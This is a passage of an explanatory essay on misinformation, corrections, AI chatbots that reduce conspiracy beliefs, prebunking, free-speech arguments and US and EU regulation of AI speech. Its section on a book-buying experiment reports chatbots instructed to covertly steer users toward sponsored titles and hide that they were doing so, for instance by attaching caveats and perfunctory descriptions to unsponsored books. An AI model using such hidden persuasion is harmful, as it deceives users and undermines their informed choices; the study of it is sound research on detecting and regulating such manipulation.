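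People who accept a correction may still rely on the falsehood. Psychologists call this the continued influence of misinformation. In an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read that a cupboard in a burning warehouse had held paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many who remembered the correction still blamed the paint and gas when asked about the fire. They did so less often if they also read about another cause, such as arson. A rebuttal that offers no other explanation leaves a gap in the story, which people fill with the falsehood.

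In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim. Many people concluded that corrections generally backfire. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found that none backfired. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that corrections usually make beliefs modestly more accurate, but that the gain often fades or is overwhelmed by politicians and the media. Wardle and colleagues still call the evidence contested and think that some groups may hold their beliefs more firmly after a correction.

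If backfire is rare, few people are as suspicious as the second resident, at least of the sources researchers use. But milder suspicion is enough to make a correction useless, because someone who expects the council to deny the rumour whether or not it is true learns nothing from the denial.

The evidence on how long the effects of corrections last is mixed. Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in 2021 and could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later. John Carey and colleagues found in 2022 that fact-checks reduced false beliefs about Covid-19 in three countries, but that the effect did not last. A fact-check published just before a vote may therefore still be effective when people vote, but a falsehood repeated for months probably needs repeated fact-checks.

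### What makes a correcting conversation work

Conversations with AI have worked better than most corrections. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short exchange with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about a fifth, and that the effect had not faded two months later. They and others wondered whether the effect came from the chatbot's evidence, its apparent neutrality or its friendly manner.

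In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature at a time. The participants started about 80 per cent confident in their conspiracy theories.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First, with GPT-4 | Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| | AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
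| | AI's replies are half as long | 13.8 |
| | Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| | Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| | AI must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second, with GPT-5.2 | Ordinary conversation | 14.6 |
| | One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the model's replies still described the theory as false, but they relied on stories and appeals to empathy and contained fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, instead of about 13. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so manner or neutrality may have a smaller effect. The single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect.

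In the second experiment, 23 per cent of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false thought the opposite after discussing it with a chatbot, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who talked about something else. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people hold such beliefs purely for comfort or company. Even participants whose friends and family mostly shared the theory lowered their belief by about seven points more than the comparison group did. Costello and colleagues suggest that conspiracy theories may survive partly because believers rarely meet evidence that addresses their own reasons for believing. An ordinary fact-check addresses the most common version of a claim, whereas a chatbot can respond to the specific photograph or document that convinced someone.

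### Believers who do not volunteer

People who agree to a conversation meant to correct their beliefs may not be the people who most need one. Costello and colleagues reply that their participants signed up for an online study without knowing it was about conspiracy theories, and that few left once they found out. In the first experiment, 38 of 1,328 eligible participants did not give a final rating. Belief also fell among those who were most certain at the start.

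This addresses the concern that only open-minded people took part, but it does not show that believers would start such a conversation in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues offered a paid chat with a political chatbot, and fewer than 1% of the people who saw the offer accepted. If firm believers responded at the same rate, an advert shown to 10,000 of them would start about 90 conversations and change the minds of about 20 people. The success with a single message offers a partial solution, because a critic does not need a believer's permission to post a tailored reply where the believer will see it.

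The averages also don't show how many people resisted. In the first experiment, excluding the version without evidence, 474 of the 1,058 participants who explained their reaction had not lowered their belief. Wardle and colleagues analysed transcripts from the 2024 study and found that resistance was central among those most invested in their theories. Some thought the chatbot naive for trusting official sources, and one complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Others got angry. Wardle and colleagues worry that such exchanges may strengthen beliefs or make people distrust chatbots in general.

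### Warning people before the rumour

If most of a falsehood's audience sees it before any correction appears, it makes sense to answer it in advance. Psychologists call this prebunking and compare it to vaccination, because people see a weakened form of the falsehood along with a rebuttal.

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested prebunking on 5,432 registered US voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o wrote material rebutting rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the electoral rolls. Some participants read this material as an article or discussed it with a chatbot, while a comparison group got material on other voting matters. Everyone then read two real published articles that spread the rumours.

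On a 0-to-10 scale, belief in the rumours rose by 0.19 in the comparison group and fell by 0.13 among those who received the warning, a difference of 0.32. One to three weeks later, after the election, the difference was 0.20. The warning also reduced belief in rumours it had not mentioned, by 0.48 at first and 0.44 later. Zerback and colleagues' warnings had worked only against the arguments they rebutted, but both sets of rumours here were about election fraud, so doubt about one could easily carry over to the other.

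These changes are small. A difference of 0.32 out of 10 equals about 3 points on the scale that Costello and colleagues used, where conversations lowered belief by 11 to 15 points. The warnings were not tailored to each person's reasons. Average belief was already 4.7 before the experiment, and 7.0 among Republicans, so many participants had probably heard the rumours, and for them the warning was a late correction. The article seemed to work about as well as the chatbot, but only about one participant in nine received the article, too few to detect a small difference.

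Warning people about a falsehood before it spreads requires predicting it. This is easier for elections, because DiResta has found that the same stories about dead voters, discarded ballots and suspicious machines return every cycle, set in a new town each time. Officials could therefore publish rebuttals months ahead, when they have time to write them. They would have no such notice of a fabricated recording of a particular candidate. Even a well-prepared warning has to reach voters who, unlike those in the experiment, are not taking part in a survey.

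## Rules for speech compared with leaving it to competition

Corrections and early warnings reach only some of the people whom a falsehood misleads. This failure does not show that officials should stop falsehoods before they spread, because someone would have to decide which claims to stop, and that person might do worse than open competition.

### Mistakes that nobody may point out

Nadine Strossen and Greg Lukianoff, in *Does free speech ‘inevitably’ lead towards truth?*, defend free speech without claiming that truth always wins. Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that open debate only has to do better than control from above. She quotes the law professor Melville Nimmer, who argued in 1984 that if public acceptance is not the best test of an idea, the only alternative is acceptance by some narrower group.

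Whether rules or open debate leaves the public with fewer errors depends on how many errors each makes at first and how quickly those errors are corrected, as some invented figures show. Suppose a government office rules on 100 disputed claims and gets 10 wrong, while open debate would leave the public wrong about 30. Critics in the open debate correct a third of the remaining errors each year, but only 2 per cent of the office's errors come to light each year because its rulings silence the people who would challenge them. The office does better for the first two years, which would help someone voting next month. After three years open debate has slightly fewer errors left (8.9 against 9.4), and after ten years it has about half an error left against the office's eight.

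The example assumes an honest office, but officials have interests of their own, and they are most likely to misjudge claims about themselves. Official views on AI also change with elections, and any power officials have over what chatbots say passes to their successors. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports on a federal proposal that singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

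Strossen's example of official error is the response to the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Officials and experts condemned the theory from early 2020, and major news outlets and social media suppressed it, but by the spring of 2021 it had regained enough support to deserve serious consideration. Whether or not the theory is true, it was a mistake to treat the question as closed. But private editors and platforms did much of the suppression, so the example is also a reason not to leave such decisions to a few companies.

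### Defences that do not need truth to win

Lukianoff, who heads the free speech group FIRE, calls free speech necessary but not sufficient for finding the truth. He thinks its main value is showing what people really think and why, which matters most when their views are dangerous. A government that bans a conspiracy theory may no longer know how many people believe it. Evidence that false claims can be as persuasive as true ones does not undermine this defence, because it is still useful to know which falsehoods are popular.

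Fake crowds are a much bigger problem for Lukianoff's defence. The officials who read 22 million comments on net neutrality, most of them forged, did not learn what Americans thought. Ranked feeds distort less, though they make the public look angrier than it is. Lukianoff therefore has a strong reason to support measures against forged accounts, including proof of personhood, but a rule that exposed every speaker's identity might stop people from saying what they think.

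Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues for protecting what AI systems produce, in response to a judge who wrote that a chatbot company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. He argues that if they are not speech, the government could dictate what chatbots say and silence them on awkward subjects. He asks readers to imagine their political enemies holding this power, and adds that 60 per cent of Americans already use AI to find information.

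Barthold's argument rests mainly on the rights of the audience. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm to the post office that they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. In a panel discussion organised by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), he added that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights himself. By then he worked for NetChoice, a trade association that represents large technology companies.

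Barthold imagines a citizen who sees ideas, weighs them and makes up his own mind. That describes the people in the 1965 case, who could see that they were receiving propaganda, but not a resident who consults the water company's apparently neutral guide without being able to see who is behind it. Her right to receive information does not obviously entitle the company to hide that it is paying. The argument from listeners' rights is therefore strong against bans but gives little reason to oppose naming sponsors. It also does not settle which parts of a chatbot count as speech. On the same panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not, and that the hard part is telling which is which.

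### Conditions the state might have to supply

Grosshanten, in *The Marketplace of Ideas at the Anocratic Fork* (2026), argues that counterspeech works only under conditions that Americans have taken for granted. Among other things, lawyers assume that counterspeech is available and reliably effective, that everyone can use it equally well, and that audiences can tell truth from falsehood. He distinguishes negative freedom (freedom from interference) from positive freedom (the ability to use that freedom). A critic whom no law silences but nobody can hear has only negative freedom. Grosshanten concludes that the government has a duty to improve public debate. He accepts that positive freedom can lead to authoritarian government if nobody checks the state's power, but thinks negative freedom can lead to oligarchy.

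Grosshanten's premises would support a duty to give critics a hearing, but his proposed test concerns what people say. It applies to speakers who have a large enough "megaphone", know that their statement is false, and are causing material and foreseeable harm, so it would spare an ordinary person who repeats a rumour. But the water company's chatbot says nothing false. He allows for a "functional equivalent" of falsity, which might cover misleading selections of facts, but officials would then have to decide which facts a fair account of privatisation must include.

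The law professor Amy Kapczynski, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, observes that judges do not leave speech in their own courtrooms to free competition. They decide who may speak, exclude hearsay and turn away astrologers who offer expert evidence. She infers that finding the truth takes institutions and rules. She is right about science and the courts, but a national debate lacks a trial's fixed question, limited number of parties and right of appeal, and the government is often one of the parties.

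Blocher argues that free speech should aim at knowledge, roughly defined as justified true belief, and not at truth alone. If a prosecutor lies to convict a guilty defendant, the jurors' belief in his guilt is true, but they do not know he is guilty. If privatisation really is the better choice, residents who vote for it because of the company's chatbot are likewise right only by luck. Blocher would object because manipulation produced their belief, while someone who cared only about true beliefs would not.

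Knowledge is a better goal for free speech than truth in an age of persuasive machines, because it explains what is wrong with tricking people into correct opinions. Conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence meet Blocher's standard, while conversations that did so through flattery would not. But the standard could be dangerous if a court used it to decide who may speak, since few people can fully justify what they believe about economics or medicine. Blocher avoids this by making knowledge the aim of free speech and not a condition for protecting it. He would apply the standard mainly where the law already treats speakers differently, as it does when a doctor and a palm reader predict the outcome of the same operation.

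### Rules about how speech competes

A content rule limits what people may say, for instance by banning false statements about election dates. A structural rule changes the conditions under which ideas compete without limiting what people may say. The table shows which premise of the classical argument each of the main structural rules would repair.

| Rule | Premise it would repair | Main weakness |
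|---|---|---|
| Name the sponsor | People judge well, because they can allow for a source's interests | Readers still lack the facts that the sponsor left out |
| Label bots | Signs of support are genuine | A fake account that carries no label looks more genuine than before |
| Give researchers access to platforms' data | Corrections arrive in time, because critics find out what to answer | Records of private conversations are sensitive |
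| Give users control over ranking | Rival ideas reach the same people | Users may choose feeds that agree with them |
| Break up or restrain dominant companies | Anyone can enter, and rival ideas reach the same people | New companies that depend on advertising may also compete to provoke |
| Fund independent reporting | Corrections arrive in time | Whoever provides the money may favour friendly outlets |

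None of these rules makes people want the truth, so the rules would help most on questions where people have no reason to prefer a wrong answer, such as how to run a water supply.

Stucke's argument about gatekeepers is a reason to combine the rules, since a second search engine would barely help a source that both engines rank on their second page. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for an international partnership of governments, also concludes that no single measure will be enough. It proposes subsidies, levies and obligations on AI services to link to news publishers. Şimşek would reserve criminal law for harms such as fraud, impersonation and electoral interference.

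The comparative defence is also weaker against structural rules than against content rules. If a regulator wrongly makes a company name its sponsor, the company and its critics can still dispute the decision, which they might be unable to do under a ban.

But a structural rule is not automatically neutral. Milton approved of the order requiring printers to register their names, which also showed the authorities whom to arrest. A government can write a ranking rule that favours its own supporters, or enforce a disclosure rule only against its opponents. People judging such a rule need to ask whether they would accept it with the other party in charge, as Barthold suggests for AI output.

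### What a label did for book buyers

Naming sponsors is the mildest rule in the table and the easiest to test. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 American e-book readers and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with a chatbot running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

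After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
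| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, so the search page hardly steered anyone. People who used the persuading chatbot picked sponsored books at nearly three times the search page's rate. Only 22.3 per cent of them noticed any bias, though four in five of the books named by those who did were sponsored. Most of the others apparently took the chatbot's advice as impartial.

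The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with warnings and labels, but the groups were small enough that the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have left people choosing sponsored books more than twice as often as they did with the search page. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the labelled chatbot was tested in a second experiment, two weeks after the first.

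The chatbots' tactics suggest why labels did so little. The persuading chatbot added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones (a gap of 55 percentage points), and it also gave unsponsored books perfunctory descriptions more often (a gap of 42 points). These two habits had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored book, although the experiment did not vary them separately. A "Sponsored" label identifies the promoted book but does not explain why the chatbot described the others less favorably. The chatbot hardly ever invented facts, so a rule against false statements would not have helped much either.

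The experiment may understate how useful labels are when more is at stake. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average no worse than the others, and readers who saw the label had little reason to avoid them. When participants could swap their book for $1, those steered by a chatbot kept it about as often as anyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 per cent more of them took the money, compared with about 1 per cent more of those who had used the search page. A label on a bad loan or a harmful medicine would give people a better reason to refuse.

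People seem to become harder to persuade when they suspect an AI system of political bias, but not when they only know that it is an AI system, so a label should say whose interests the speaker serves. "The water company pays for this adviser" is likely to help residents more than "This is an AI system". Even if most residents ignore a sponsor label, journalists and opponents may see it and provide the missing facts.

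Hiding the sales pitch reduced the chatbot's success from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent. Rules that punish hidden selling could make it even less profitable if investigators can detect it. Salvi and colleagues think labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating recommendations from advertising, having independent auditors check the instructions that companies give their chatbots, or limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use.

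### American law since 2012

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor, as Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had done. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the remedy for false speech "is speech that is true", and noted that the public had already ridiculed Alvarez and that the government could publish a database of medal winners. The conditions for counterspeech were nearly ideal, because one man had told a public lie that anyone with the right list could check.

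As Kapczynski notes, the American government can punish false or misleading commercial speech but not false or misleading political speech. Regulators could therefore more easily act against a chatbot that deceives book buyers than against one that deceives voters. Rules that require political ads to name their sponsors are legally more secure than bans on political falsehoods. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' political spending but upheld the requirement for advertisers to identify themselves.

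*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as expression and held that a state may not interfere with that selection to achieve its own idea of balance. She wrote that a "well-functioning sphere of expression", with information from many sources, was the whole purpose of the First Amendment. *First Amendment Governance* (2025) argues that the Court has nevertheless largely abandoned the idea that the state should protect debate from powerful private companies, and that this leaves room only for modest measures such as disclosure rules and a narrow ban on false election speech.

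Kagan left open the status of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", which fairly describes pure engagement optimisation. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block a California law on personalised feeds for children. According to Masnick (2026), who is highly critical of the ruling, the law requires parental consent for such feeds and limits children to an hour a day by default. If other courts agree that recommending posts is less protected than removing them, legislators will also have more freedom to regulate ranking for adults.

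The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI output is speech, and lower courts have mostly avoided the question.

- In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies after her son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but the judge declined at that stage to hold that the words were protected. The parties later settled.
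- In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over false accusations by its chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation law and put off the new questions about AI.
- In September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that this was mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, so the ruling says little about free speech. The company appealed.

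xAI has also challenged a Californian law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block it, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defence of that decision on appeal. This case matters more for structural rules than the others do, because it could affect how much a state can make AI companies reveal.

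Courts may still give AI output strong protection. In *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, Calvert (2026) cites the Supreme Court's 2011 decision on violent video games as a barrier to weaker protection for new media. But books and films are also protected, and their publishers can still be liable for defamation or fraud.

### The European Union's approach

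Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, but the company need not have intended the harm.

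This comes close to the philosophers' accounts of manipulation, but the harm requirement excludes many cases. Steering a reader towards one of two similarly good books would hardly count as significant harm, even though most readers in Salvi and colleagues' study didn't notice the steering. The water company's disguised adviser is a harder case, because a regulator would have to show that residents would have voted differently and that the sale harmed them. The labelled advocate would probably be legal.

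The Digital Services Act relies more on structural rules. Online platforms must say who is behind each advert, explain the main factors in their rankings and avoid designs that deceive or manipulate users. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also keep a public archive of adverts, let approved researchers study their data and offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. These larger platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. This duty is closer to a content rule because a regulator must judge whether a platform has done enough about what its users say.

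In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected that anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of verified identity, that the advert archive did not work properly, and that researchers could not access public data. None of these complaints concerned a particular opinion. American officials, including Vice President JD Vance, nevertheless presented the action as an attack on free speech.

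Disclosure rules can also reduce the amount of speech. A separate EU regulation, in force since October 2025, requires political adverts to carry labels naming the sponsor and the amount paid, and limits targeting. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, citing legal uncertainty. This removed political adverts with hidden sponsors from those platforms, but it also stopped small campaigns from buying adverts there to answer rumours.
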